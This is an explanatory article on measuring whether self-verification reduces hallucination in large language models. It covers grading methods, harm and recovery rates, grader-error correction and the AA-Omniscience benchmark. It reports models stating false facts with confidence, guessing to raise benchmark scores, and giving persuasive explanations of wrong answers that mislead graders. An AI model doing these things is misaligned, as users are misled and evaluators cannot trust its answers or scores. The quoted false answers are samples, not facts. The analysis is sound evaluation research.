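# Does self-verification reduce hallucination in large language models? Measurement and evidence

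## What counts as a hallucination and as self-verification

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, one piece at a time, what is likely to come next. Its developers train it on an enormous body of writing, then train it further to act as an assistant. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on models of this kind. Their prose is nearly always grammatical and often right, but some of it is false, and readers can't tell which parts from the tone. Researchers call the false statements hallucinations. One simple remedy is to have the model check its own answer before the user sees it. The measured effect depends on the model and the question, but also on what the experimenter counts as a hallucination, what counts as a check, and which denominator is used for the final percentage.

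### False, unsupported and badly reasoned answers

OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". In the technical paper behind it, also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three tries it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since his birthday is in autumn. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, reports that later models also failed on an obscure acronym. Asked what "PGGB" stands for, ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy", and none of them admitted to not knowing.

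The 2025 paper's example "Greatings. How kan eye help?" contains a different kind of error, a fluency error. The spelling is bad, but the greeting makes no false claim. Models rarely make such errors because spelling follows patterns that recur throughout the training text. A private person's birthday may appear there only once, in an obituary, and no pattern predicts it. Kalai and colleagues use this to derive a rough lower bound on the error rate. If a fifth of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a model should get at least a fifth of birthday facts wrong after its first stage of training.

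The invented birthday is a factual error, a statement that conflicts with the facts. When a user asks about a text they have supplied, an answer can also be unfaithful, meaning that it departs from the text. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a summary claiming that the US drug regulator rejected the first Ebola vaccine, when the article said the regulator approved it in 2019. That summary is both unfaithful and false, but an answer can have one fault without the other. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, imagines a passage that names the previous holder of an office and a question about who holds it today. An answer that copies the name from the passage is faithful but false, while one that gives the newer name may be true but is not supported by the passage. Alansari and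 Luqman (2026), in *HalluScore*, a benchmark of Arabic questions, class unsupported content as hallucination even when it is correct, a rule that makes sense for summaries but would be odd for a general-knowledge quiz.

Broadly defined, a hallucination is a statement that a model presents as true but that is false or unsupported by the supplied source.

Wrong reasoning steps also count as hallucinations. Suppose a train leaves at 9:40 and the journey takes 85 minutes. A model writes that 85 minutes is an hour and a quarter, and concludes that the train arrives at 10:55. The addition is correct, but the conversion is wrong, and the train actually arrives at 11:05. Two errors can sometimes cancel and leave a correct answer, so a grader who checks only the final answer will miss some wrong steps.

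The boundaries between these categories are unclear. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. They treat this as a contradiction of the user's prompt, though one could equally call it a counting error. Schemes for classifying hallucinations overlap, and the field has not settled on one.

The sorting still matters for self-checking because it determines what a model can check its answer against. A model checking a summary can reread the article, and a model checking a sum can redo it. A model that gave a wrong birthday has only the memory that produced the error. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) reports results that fit this pattern, from tests in which models from several developers revised their own answers. On logic puzzles, where a model can test a proposed solution against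 the stated constraints, revision turned a right answer into a wrong one on at most 2.1% of questions. On hard reasoning and expert-knowledge questions, it did so on up to 13.25%. This comparison is only suggestive, because one type of puzzle was the only easy-to-check task.

### Judging, revising and declining

"Self-checking" can mean several different operations, and a good result for one of them says little about the others.

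In self-verification, the model judges or re-tests its own answer without outside evidence or another model, and gives a verdict. It can err by passing wrong answers or by rejecting right ones, so *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) measures both the share of wrong answers that the model flags and the share of right answers that it preserves. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that the model passes as correct instead of flagging, and it can be very high. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, a study of 29 open models, Zhang (2026) describes a run in which OLMo-3-7B answered 1,319 school arithmetic problems and then had to choose whether to keep or change each answer. The procedure kept all 1,301 answers that were in readable form, 869 by explicit verdict and 432 by default, but only 533 of the 1,301 were right.

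Self-correction also produces a revised answer. The model usually receives the question again with its earlier answer and an instruction to reconsider, then writes a second answer that may replace the first. Zhang tested five wordings of the instruction with 11 models on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, holding the initial answers fixed. Average accuracy fell with all five wordings, but least with a neutral request. More forceful instructions to switch led models to change additional answers, and more of these changes introduced errors than corrected them.

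Abstention means declining to answer or saying that the answer is unknown. A check can lead a model to abstain without first trying to correct its answer. In the procedure that Kalai and colleagues tested in 2026, the model answers a question twice, independently, and then judges whether its two answers agree. The user gets the first answer if they agree; otherwise the model abstains. Abstention can also be partial. Huang points out that when a document gives an event's location but not its date, giving the location and abstaining only on the date tells the user more than refusing the whole question.

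External verification uses something outside the model, such as documents, a calculator or other tool, a different model, or a person. Stav and colleagues insist on distinguishing it from self-verification, since a gain from outside feedback does not show that a model can recognize its own mistakes. Huang emphasizes what information the second pass has that the first lacked. Chain-of-Verification has a model write test questions about its draft and answer them separately. This may free the model from the draft's wording, but the answers still come from the same memory. Sampling several answers and looking for agreement has the same weakness, because a model can repeat a popular misconception in every sample.

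There is some evidence that much of the improvement comes from external feedback. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, compares published results for self-correction with and without external or stronger feedback on arithmetic, commonsense, planning and coding tasks. Self-correction alone gave mixed and often negative results, while the condition with external or stronger feedback beat the baseline in every row. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of external checking, because some of those rows rely on an oracle, a signal drawn from the answer key that determines when the model stops revising and that isn't available in practice.

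### Three rates from one set of answers

SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions, sorts responses into correct, incorrect and not attempted, because a model may decline to answer. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes the ideal as many correct answers and few incorrect ones, though these aims can conflict.

Take a run of 100 questions in which a model gets 60 right, gets 25 wrong and declines 15. Three rates describe it:

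- Wrong-answer rate: wrong answers divided by all questions asked, 25/100 = 25%.
- Error rate among answers: wrong answers divided by questions the model chose to answer, 25/85 = 29.4%.
- Coverage: the share of questions the model chose to answer, 85/100 = 85%.

The wrong-answer rate is the product of the other two (0.85 × 0.294 = 0.25), so it can fall because the answers got better or because the model gave fewer answers. Some benchmarks use other denominators or subtract points for wrong answers.

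The choice of rate can change how two models compare. On SimpleQA, OpenAI reports that gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% of questions right, got 26% wrong and declined 52%, while the older o4-mini got 24% right, got 75% wrong and declined 1%. The older model has slightly higher accuracy over all questions, but the newer one gave about a third as many wrong answers. Most of that drop came from answering fewer questions. As a share of the questions each model answered, errors fell only from about 76% to 54%, so the newer model was still wrong in more than half of its answers.

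According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, on factual questions answered from memory, and gives more correct and more incorrect answers.

### What a check can do to an answer

A revision can keep a right answer, make a right answer wrong, fix a wrong answer, or leave it wrong. Suppose that in the run of 100, the model revises its 85 answers and leaves the 15 refusals alone. It keeps 56 of the 60 right answers and makes 4 wrong, and it fixes 9 of the 25 wrong answers and leaves 16 wrong. The run now has 65 right answers and 20 wrong ones.

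Zhang describes such results with two conditional rates. The harm rate is the share of right answers that the revision breaks, 4/60 or 6.7%. The recovery rate is the share of wrong answers that it fixes, 9/25 or 36%. The net change is then

change in correct answers = (wrong answers × recovery rate) − (right answers × harm rate),

which gives 9 − 4 = 5. The size of the two pools matters as much as the rates. Had the model started with 80 right answers and 5 wrong ones, the same two rates would have fixed about 2 and broken about 5, and an equally skilled revision would have made the results worse.

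This happened in two of Zhang's own cases. Llama-3.1-70B initially answered 89% of BoolQ questions correctly, and Llama-3.1-8B initially answered 17% of a set of arithmetic problems correctly. Each then fixed 35% of its wrong answers.

| Model and test | Right, kept | Right, broken | Wrong, fixed | Wrong, left | Harm rate | Net change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 186 | 44 | 381 | 708 | 19.1% | +25.5 points |
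| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 2,762 | 159 | 122 | 227 | 5.4% | −1.1 points |

The smaller model changed right answers to wrong ones at more than three times the larger model's rate, but it still had a large net gain because it started with so few right answers. Its starting accuracy is suspiciously low. Zhang counts a missing answer as wrong, so part of the gain may come from answers that were missing or garbled the first time rather than from corrected arithmetic.

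Accuracy can also stay nearly the same when revision changes many answers. When Stav and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 revise its answers to a set of hard multiple-choice reasoning problems, accuracy went from 35% to 34.5%. Revision corrected a wrong answer on 12.75% of all questions and replaced a right answer with a wrong one on 13.25%. That means it spoiled 38% of the answers that were initially right.

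Withholding, by contrast, only removes answers. Each of the three different checks in the table below reduces the number of wrong answers in the run of 100 questions from 25 to 20.

| Check | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Wrong-answer rate | Error rate among answers | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 25 | 15 | 25% | 29.4% | 85% |
| Revises: fixes 9, breaks 4 | 65 | 20 | 15 | 20% | 23.5% | 85% |
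| Withholds 5 wrong and 1 right | 59 | 20 | 21 | 20% | 25.3% | 79% |
| Withholds a fifth of answers at random | 48 | 20 | 32 | 20% | 29.4% | 68% |

The last check cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. It discards 17 answers at random, 5 wrong and 12 right, yet its wrong-answer rate matches that of the other two. Its failure to discriminate shows in the error rate among the remaining answers, which is unchanged.

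The agreement check that Kalai and colleagues ran on SimpleQA was considerably better than chance at removing wrong answers. With Gemini 3 Pro, correct answers fell from 71% of questions to 61%, and the paper's net score (correct minus wrong) implies that wrong answers fell from about 28% to about 9%. The share of questions answered dropped from about 99% to 70%, and the error rate among those answers from about 28% to 13%. Per hundred questions, the check removed roughly 19 wrong answers and 10 right ones, whereas removing the same number at random would have taken out about 8 wrong and 21 right. The model's disagreement with itself therefore helped identify wrong answers, but the check did not supply the missing facts.

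## Grading: telling false statements from badly worded ones

A wrong-answer rate depends on the grader, the person, program or model that marks answers right or wrong. Human graders are the usual standard, but they are slow and expensive, so most experiments use automatic ones. An automatic grader may mistake a clumsy, long or unexpected answer for a false one. A self-check that only changes the wording of a model's answers could therefore seem to change how many are false.

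### Fluent falsehoods and clumsy truths

A sentence can be fluent or garbled, and true or false, in any combination. The table gives four versions of one sentence, each with its word-overlap score against the fluent, true version.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent | "Jane Austen's novel Pride and Prejudice first appeared in London in 1813." (1.00) | "Jane Austen's novel Pride and Prejudice first appeared in London in 1831." (0.92) |
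| Not fluent | "Pride an Prejudise furst apeared Londun 1813." (0.21) | "Pride an Prejudise furst apeared Londun 1831." (0.11) |

The score is ROUGE-L, a measure for comparing a machine's summary with a human one. It is twice the length of the longest sequence of words that appear in the same order in both texts, divided by the total number of words in the two texts. Changing only the date leaves 11 of 12 words in place, so the false sentence scores 22/24, or 0.92. The misspelt true sentence shares only "Pride" and "1813" with the reference and scores 4/19, or 0.21. Studies of question answering often count anything below 0.3 as a hallucination, so they would mark the true sentence as a hallucination but not the false one.

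Perplexity has a similar weakness. It measures how improbable a text is according to a language model:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of each word, given the words before it).

Suppose the model gives 1831 a tenth of the probability of 1813. Replacing 1813 with 1831 in a 12-word sentence then raises perplexity by only about 21%, because the change is averaged over all the words, whereas each misspelling raises perplexity separately. If a birthday is obscure, a false date may be just as probable as the true one, and perplexity then can't be used to tell which is right.

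In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), trained annotators marked unsupported words in one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. The best of four systems put unsupported material in 73% of its summaries. One system turned Zac Goldsmith, a Conservative candidate for mayor of London, into "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" and said he had won the election. ROUGE scores correlated only weakly with the annotators' judgements of faithfulness (0.16 to 0.20, where 1 is perfect). This was partly because ROUGE measures overlap with a reference summary, and 77% of the reference summaries also contained something the article did not support. BBC journalists had written them and added background from their own knowledge. A summary could therefore closely resemble its reference and still be unfaithful to the article.

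### Four ways to test truth

The simplest test checks whether the response contains the stored correct answer, usually after removing capitals and punctuation. It marks a correct answer wrong when the model uses a different word for it. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about what a topographic map shows, where the stored answer is "relief" and the model answers "elevation". The test also ignores the rest of the response, so it accepts "Paris, founded in 1887" as the capital of France despite the false date.

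Some researchers loosen the match by scoring word overlap with ROUGE and passing answers that reach a cutoff. In another of Janiak and colleagues' examples, a model correctly dates *Pride and Prejudice* in a 12-word sentence. The stored answer is just "1813", so the sentence scores 2/13 (0.15) and fails. The wrong answer "23 episodes" scores 0.5 against the correct "24 episodes" and passes.

An entailment model takes two texts and estimates the probability that the first supports the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. To grade a summary, the researcher supplies the article as the first text and the summary as the second, then sets a cutoff on the probability of support. This comes closer to measuring meaning than counting words does. In Maynez and colleagues' study, entailment scores correlated at 0.43 with human judgements of faithfulness, and using them to pick among the four systems'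 summaries raised the share of faithful ones from 26.9% to 31.5%. But the test only measures whether the first text supports the second, so it cannot recognize a true statement that the source omits. It is also easy to game, since an article always entails its own first sentence, even when that sentence is a poor summary.

Longer texts mix true and false statements, and one verdict on a whole biography hides the mixture. *FActScore*, a metric that Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) introduced in *FActScore*, handles this in steps:

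1. Split the text into short statements that each contain a single piece of information.
2. Check each statement against a chosen knowledge source, such as an encyclopedia.
3. Divide the number of supported statements by the total number of statements.
4. Average the result over all the prompts that the model answered.

A biography with ten statements, eight of them supported, scores 80%. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of FActScore, lists the assumptions behind this score: support is never debatable, every statement matters equally, and the source does not conflict with itself. A wrong middle name therefore lowers the score as much as an invented criminal conviction. A true statement also lowers the score if it is missing from the source.

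The metric also measures precision but not recall. If eight of ten statements are supported and a self-check deletes everything except two supported ones, the score rises from 80% to 100%, though the reader has lost six true statements. A model can also raise its score by declining to write difficult biographies, because the average leaves them out. This matters for Chain-of-Verification, whose biography results use this metric.

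In the fourth method, another language model judges the response after being given the question and the stored answer. Such a grader can accept "elevation" when the stored answer is "relief", and reject 23 episodes when the stored answer is 24. It can still miss a false detail that the stored answer doesn't cover, because it then has to rely on its own memory. Its judgments also depend on how the instructions define hallucination.

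### Automatic labels against 900 human ones

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, measured how much the instructions matter. They sampled 300 questions from three datasets, covering trivia, questions that require combining facts, and questions that invite common misconceptions. Three small open models answered each question, giving 900 answers.

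Under their labelling rule, an answer is a hallucination if it contradicts the stored answer or contains a specific, checkable detail that is false. For example, "Paris, founded in 1887" is a hallucination because the date is false. True extra detail and "I am not sure" are both acceptable. Annotators could search the web when the stored answer was not enough to decide.

One annotator labelled all 900 answers and found 401 hallucinations. A second independently labelled 300 of them and agreed on 271, or 90.3%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.81. The study then compared automatic graders with the first annotator. In the table, "support" marks instructions for a model to flag anything the stored answer does not support, and "truth" marks instructions to flag only contradictions and false details.

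| Automatic grader | Correct answers flagged (of 499) | Hallucinations missed (of 401) | Kappa, range over the three answering models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L, tuned cutoff | 63 | 195 | 0.35–0.47 |
| Entailment model, standard cutoff | 468 | 6 | 0.03–0.05 |
| GPT-5.4, support | 381 | 4 | 0.02–0.31 |
| GPT-5.4, truth | 76 | 47 | 0.62–0.78 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, support | 84 | 43 | 0.69–0.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, truth | 54 | 58 | 0.71–0.76 |
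| Llama-3-8B, truth | 26 | 260 | 0.22–0.47 |

The entailment model flagged 94% of the correct answers, mainly because it was used poorly, since a stored answer of one or two words cannot support a paragraph. GPT-5.4 did nearly the same when it followed the support instructions literally. Claude Opus 4.7 gave similar results under the support and truth instructions, apparently because it read the support instructions more loosely. A stronger model is therefore not automatically a better grader, though a weak one can be very bad. Llama-3-8B passed every simple test of the truth instructions but missed 65% of the real hallucinations.

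The two sets of instructions also differed in length and layout, so Valjakka and colleagues wrote a short and a structured version of each and ran all four with GPT-5-mini. The support versions reached a kappa of 0.41 and 0.31, and the truth versions reached 0.71 and 0.74. The definition affected kappa much more than the layout did.

A further test used 138 answers that both annotators had accepted, each cut down to its core. One response said that the River Yarra flows through Melbourne and added, correctly, that Melbourne is the capital of Victoria. GPT-5-mini with the support instructions flagged the full sentence but accepted the core answer. Across all 138 answers, the share it flagged fell from 53% to 23% after the cuts. Under this grader, a self-check that only removed true asides would appear to reduce hallucination by a large amount.

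The human labels also depend on what researchers count as a hallucination. When a response answers the main question but adds invented facts, Alansari and Luqman call it a partial hallucination and put it in their non-hallucinated group, whereas Valjakka and colleagues count it as a full hallucination. Janiak and colleagues count refusals as hallucinations. If a self-check turned wrong answers into refusals, the hallucination rate would fall under Valjakka and colleagues' rule but not change under Janiak and colleagues'.

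### How the grader changes the ranking

Valjakka and colleagues compared graders but did not use them to re-rank detectors, which are methods for predicting which answers are wrong without seeing the correct ones. Janiak and colleagues scored several detectors against two sets of labels for the same answers, one from ROUGE with the usual 0.3 cutoff and one from GPT-4o-mini. A detector's score is the probability that it rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

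Answer length was the best of nine detectors on Mistral-7B's answers to real Google queries when ROUGE supplied the labels, scoring 0.93. Under the grading model's labels, it scored 0.63 and came sixth. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings vary, rose from sixth place to first, although its score fell from 0.84 to 0.73. ROUGE had been marking long answers wrong even when they were correct, so a detector that measured length was predicting ROUGE's bias. Perplexity fell from 0.85 to 0.58, a drop of 31% from its original score. The paper's abstract reports this drop as 45.9% because it divides by the lower score.

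The model's labels can also be wrong. Janiak and colleagues had three human annotators grade each of 200 answers and found that the model's labels agreed with theirs at a kappa of 0.72, against 0.14 for ROUGE. They chose the 200 to bring out disagreements between the two graders, so ROUGE looks worse than it would on a random sample. Valjakka and colleagues' range of 0.35 to 0.47 is a fairer estimate for ROUGE, although it relies on cutoffs of 0.03 to 0.07, tuned to human labels, instead of 0.3.

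The choice of grader can reverse a result. Janiak and colleagues also ran Mistral-7B with five short sample answers in the prompt. Adding the samples raised its accuracy on the Google queries from 7.8% to 20.9% when graded by ROUGE, but lowered it from 39.0% to 35.8% when graded by GPT-4o-mini. The samples had mostly brought the format of the answers closer to that of the stored ones. A revision step that shortens answers could likewise make accuracy appear to improve when it hasn't.

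Some studies use a detector's score as the hallucination rate. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had models mark key facts from the question and refer back to them in the answer. They report that hallucination fell from 21.2% to 14.9%, as measured by SelfCheckGPT, which tests whether a response agrees with the model's other responses to the same prompt. As they acknowledge, more consistent answers score better whether or not they are correct. The better evidence for the method is that it raised accuracy on most of their tests.

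### Correcting a rate for grader error

Even a fairly good grader can badly distort a low hallucination rate. Suppose 5% of answers are hallucinations and the grader is right 90% of the time on both hallucinations and good answers. Out of 1,000 answers, the grader correctly flags 45 of the 50 hallucinations and wrongly flags 95 of the 950 good answers. The measured rate is 140/1,000, or 14%, which is nearly three times the true rate, and about two thirds of the flagged answers are good ones.

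Two numbers describe the grader. The catch rate is the share of hallucinations it flags, or one minus its false acceptance rate, and the false-alarm rate is the share of good answers it flags. Then

measured rate = true rate × catch rate + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate,

and solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate).

In the example, the corrected value is (0.14 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.05. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

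These numbers are realistic. With the structured truth instructions, GPT-5-mini caught 85% of the hallucinations in Valjakka and colleagues' data and wrongly flagged 11% of the good answers. It measured a hallucination rate of 44.1%, close to the true 44.6%, because its 56 false alarms nearly cancelled out its 60 misses. If the true rate were 5%, the same grader would measure about 15%.

Grader error also makes improvements look smaller. If a self-check halves the true hallucination rate from 5% to 2.5%, the rate measured by a grader that is right 90% of the time falls only from 14% to 12%, and a reader would conclude that the check barely works.

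The formula needs good estimates of the two error rates, which come from a sample that people have labelled. When the true rate is low, small errors in the false-alarm rate can change the result substantially. An estimate of the false-alarm rate from 100 good answers has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. Using 7% instead of 10% in the formula gives a true rate of 8.4%, while 13% gives 1.3% and 15% gives a negative result. If the catch rate and the false-alarm rate are equal, the grader's verdicts carry no information and the formula divides by zero.

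The error rates used to correct a grader's results must also come from the same kind of answers it is grading. GPT-5-mini's false-alarm rate was 6.5% on Gemma-2-9B's answers and 21.1% on Mistral-7B's. Its grades gave Mistral-7B a hallucination rate of 53%, close to the true 51%. Correcting that figure with the error rates from Gemma-2-9B's answers gives 62%, which is further from the true rate than the uncorrected figure.

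This is a serious problem for experiments on self-checking, because a check may change the length and style of the answers. Valjakka and colleagues' three best graders disagreed with the annotator on 4–5% of answers of up to 32 tokens (words or pieces of words), but on 18–19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. A careful experimenter would therefore have people label separate samples from before and after the check. The correction also assumes that those people make no mistakes, although Valjakka and colleagues' two annotators disagreed on nearly 10% of answers. It adjusts only the total, so it does not identify which answers the grader got wrong.

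### Convincing wrong explanations

Showing graders the model's reasoning may not do much to reduce these errors. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 19 undergraduates and 40 competition-style mathematics problems. Each student judged eight answers without the model's explanation and eight with it. They were right 83.6% of the time without the explanation and 80.9% with it. That gap is about four judgements out of roughly 150 of each kind, which is too small to show that the explanations did harm, but they evidently didn't help much.

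Three models judging the same answers benefited far more from the explanation. When they had to give an immediate verdict, the explanation raised their average accuracy from 55% to 85%. Much of this gain probably came from having any reasoning at all to work from, since they also reached 85% without the explanation when they could reason first.

Training models to produce responses that people prefer may make their explanations of wrong answers more persuasive. Zhu and colleagues followed one 8-billion-parameter model, Tulu 3.1, through its training. They looked at its wrong answers to school arithmetic problems that grading models had accepted when they saw only the answer. Reading the explanation led the graders to catch 72% of these errors before Tulu's preference training and 60% afterwards. Across seven models, the more accurate ones tended to write explanations that were less useful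 for telling right answers from wrong ones.

Presentation can affect people in a similar way. When Nguyen and colleagues highlighted the facts that an answer took from the question, participants working under time pressure judged the answer in 47 seconds on average instead of 62, and they recognized correct answers more reliably. But the highlights also tended to make them accept wrong answers.

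## Closed-book factual questions: the AA-Omniscience benchmark

Automatic graders make fewer mistakes on short answers than on long ones, so questions with one short answer, such as a date or a version number, are well suited to counting factual errors. AA-Omniscience is a benchmark of such questions from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models. It is closed-book, meaning that the model answers without a passage, search engine or other tool. Models may also decline to answer, so the benchmark measures both how often a model answers correctly and how often it gives a wrong answer instead of declining.

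### Questions, grades and the October 2026 revision

The original version of AA-Omniscience had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and a combined domain of science, engineering and mathematics (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). An automated system built on GPT-5 drew the questions from academic and industry sources, then rewrote or removed those that were ambiguous or depended on a particular text. For example, it narrowed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" by specifying a Privy Council case decided in 2020, and removed a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation last changed. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that having GPT-5 write the questions may favour models from the same family.

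Artificial Analysis tells each model to give only the answer, and that admitting ignorance is better than answering incorrectly. A grading model then assigns one of four grades. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the stored answer is 24.8. A response of "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct because it lacks the required detail, "28.0" is incorrect, and "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted. Some of the rules are debatable. Giving a software version as 1.5 instead of 1.5.0 is graded incorrect rather than partially correct. A response that says it doesn't know who proposed a thought experiment, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet, counts as not attempted even though Ginet is right.

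In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced this set with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had already published, added new ones, and corrected others that were ambiguous or contained errors. The grading model, originally Gemini 2.5 Flash, is now GPT-5.6 Luna. Most models score lower on version 1.1 because the questions changed, so old and new scores are not comparable.

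### The denominator of the hallucination rate

Besides accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, Artificial Analysis reports two measures:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partially correct + declined)

net score = 100 × (correct − wrong) / all questions

The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, which includes wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. The run of 100 questions in the first section had 60 right answers, 25 wrong ones and 15 refusals. Its hallucination rate is 25/40, or 62.5%, and its net score is 60 − 25 = 35. The 25 wrong answers are 25% of all questions and 29.4% of the questions answered.

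Of these three percentages, only the hallucination rate can rise because a model has learned something. Suppose the model learns the answers to ten questions it used to decline, so that it now has 70 right, 25 wrong and 5 declined. Its wrong-answer rate stays at 25% and its error rate among answers falls to 26.3%, but its hallucination rate rises to 25/30, or 83.3%.

This makes the rate a poor way to judge a self-check. The table applies both measures to the three checks from the first section, each of which cut wrong answers from 25 to 20.

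| Check | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 25 | 15 | 62.5% | 35 |
| Revises: fixes 9, breaks 4 | 65 | 20 | 15 | 57.1% | 45 |
| Withholds 5 wrong and 1 right | 59 | 20 | 21 | 48.8% | 39 |
| Withholds a fifth of answers at random | 48 | 20 | 32 | 38.5% | 28 |

The check that discards answers at random has the lowest hallucination rate and the worst net score. It turned 12 correct answers into refusals, each of which increased the denominator of the hallucination rate.

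### Different leaders on different measures

In early December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* in both net score (67) and accuracy (79%). Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rates, at 4% each.

Fable 5.2's hallucination rate can be calculated from its other two scores. If it answered 79% of the questions correctly and its net score was 67, then it answered about 12% incorrectly. Dividing that 12% by the 21% it didn't get right gives a hallucination rate of about 57%. Because the published scores are rounded, the true rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.

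Figures for two earlier models support this arithmetic. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that, on the old version of the benchmark, Fable 5.1 had higher accuracy than Fable 5 but also a higher hallucination rate, and that their net scores were level. Calculating the net scores from accuracy and hallucination rate gives about 43 for both. The next table shows wrong answers and net scores for four models from the benchmark's launch, calculated from their published accuracy and hallucination rates.

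| Model (version 1 of the benchmark) | Correct | Wrong | Partial or declined | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% | −6 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 33% | 48% | 5 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 22% | 64% | 0 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | −10 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65% | 22% | 13% | 64% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% | 43 |

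Claude 4.5 Haiku and Claude Fable 5 both answered 22% of questions incorrectly, but their hallucination rates were 26% and 64%. Haiku avoided errors mostly by declining to answer, while Fable 5 knew far more of the answers. When the benchmark launched, Grok 4 led on accuracy, Claude 4.1 Opus on net score and Haiku on hallucination rate. A model can also improve on one measure while getting worse on another. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, Opus 5 gained 7 points over Opus 4.8, but its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%.

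Very small models can score well on the hallucination rate for the same reason as Haiku. LFM3-1.7B, which has only about 1.7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), had the third-lowest rate in December, 8%. A model that got only 3 questions in 100 right and 4 wrong, and declined the other 93, would have a hallucination rate of 4/97, or 4%, the same as Gemini 4 Carbon's. A model that declined every question would have a perfect rate of 0%.

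Gemini 4 Carbon's 4% rate means that it answered at most about 4 in 100 questions incorrectly, against roughly 12 for Fable 5.2. But Fable 5.2 had the top three net scores, at different effort settings, and the third was 64. Carbon's net score was therefore no higher than 64, so it answered at most about two thirds of the questions correctly. Users who can't check the answers might reasonably prefer Carbon, but those who can would probably get more from Fable 5.2.

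The Fable scores may also reflect more than one model. When Fable 5 came out in June, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the model had passed 9% of the AA-Omniscience questions to an older one, Claude Opus 4.8. The December entries for Fable 5.2 are labelled "default fallback", so they may include another model's answers too.

Artificial Analysis also includes both accuracy and the hallucination rate in its overall Intelligence Index, where accuracy has a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. With these weights, a model's index score can fall slightly when it learns more. Suppose a model has 79 right answers, 12 wrong ones and 9 refusals, which is roughly Fable 5.2's record. If it learns the answer to one question that it used to decline, its higher accuracy raises the score by 0.10 points, but its hallucination rate rises from 57% to 60%, which lowers the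 score by 0.14 points.

### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Most benchmarks don't penalize wrong answers, and Kalai and colleagues (2025) argue that this is one reason hallucinations persist after training. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer earns nothing, the same as "I don't know", guessing can't lower the score. Even a guess at someone's birthday, with a one-in-365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than declining to answer.

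Kalai and colleagues compare two hypothetical models with the same knowledge. One declines to answer whenever it is unsure and never hallucinates, and the other always guesses. On tests that mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", the guesser scores higher, so developers who tune their models to do well on such tests will tend to produce guessers. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, and nine grade answers this way. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but under its instructions an admission of ignorance may still score lower than a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

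Their remedy is a penalty that depends on how confident a model should be before it answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses k points. A model with probability p of being right has an expected score of

p − k(1 − p)

if it answers. This is above zero when p/(1 − p) is greater than k. To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence threshold t, the benchmark's designer therefore sets

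k = t/(1 − t).

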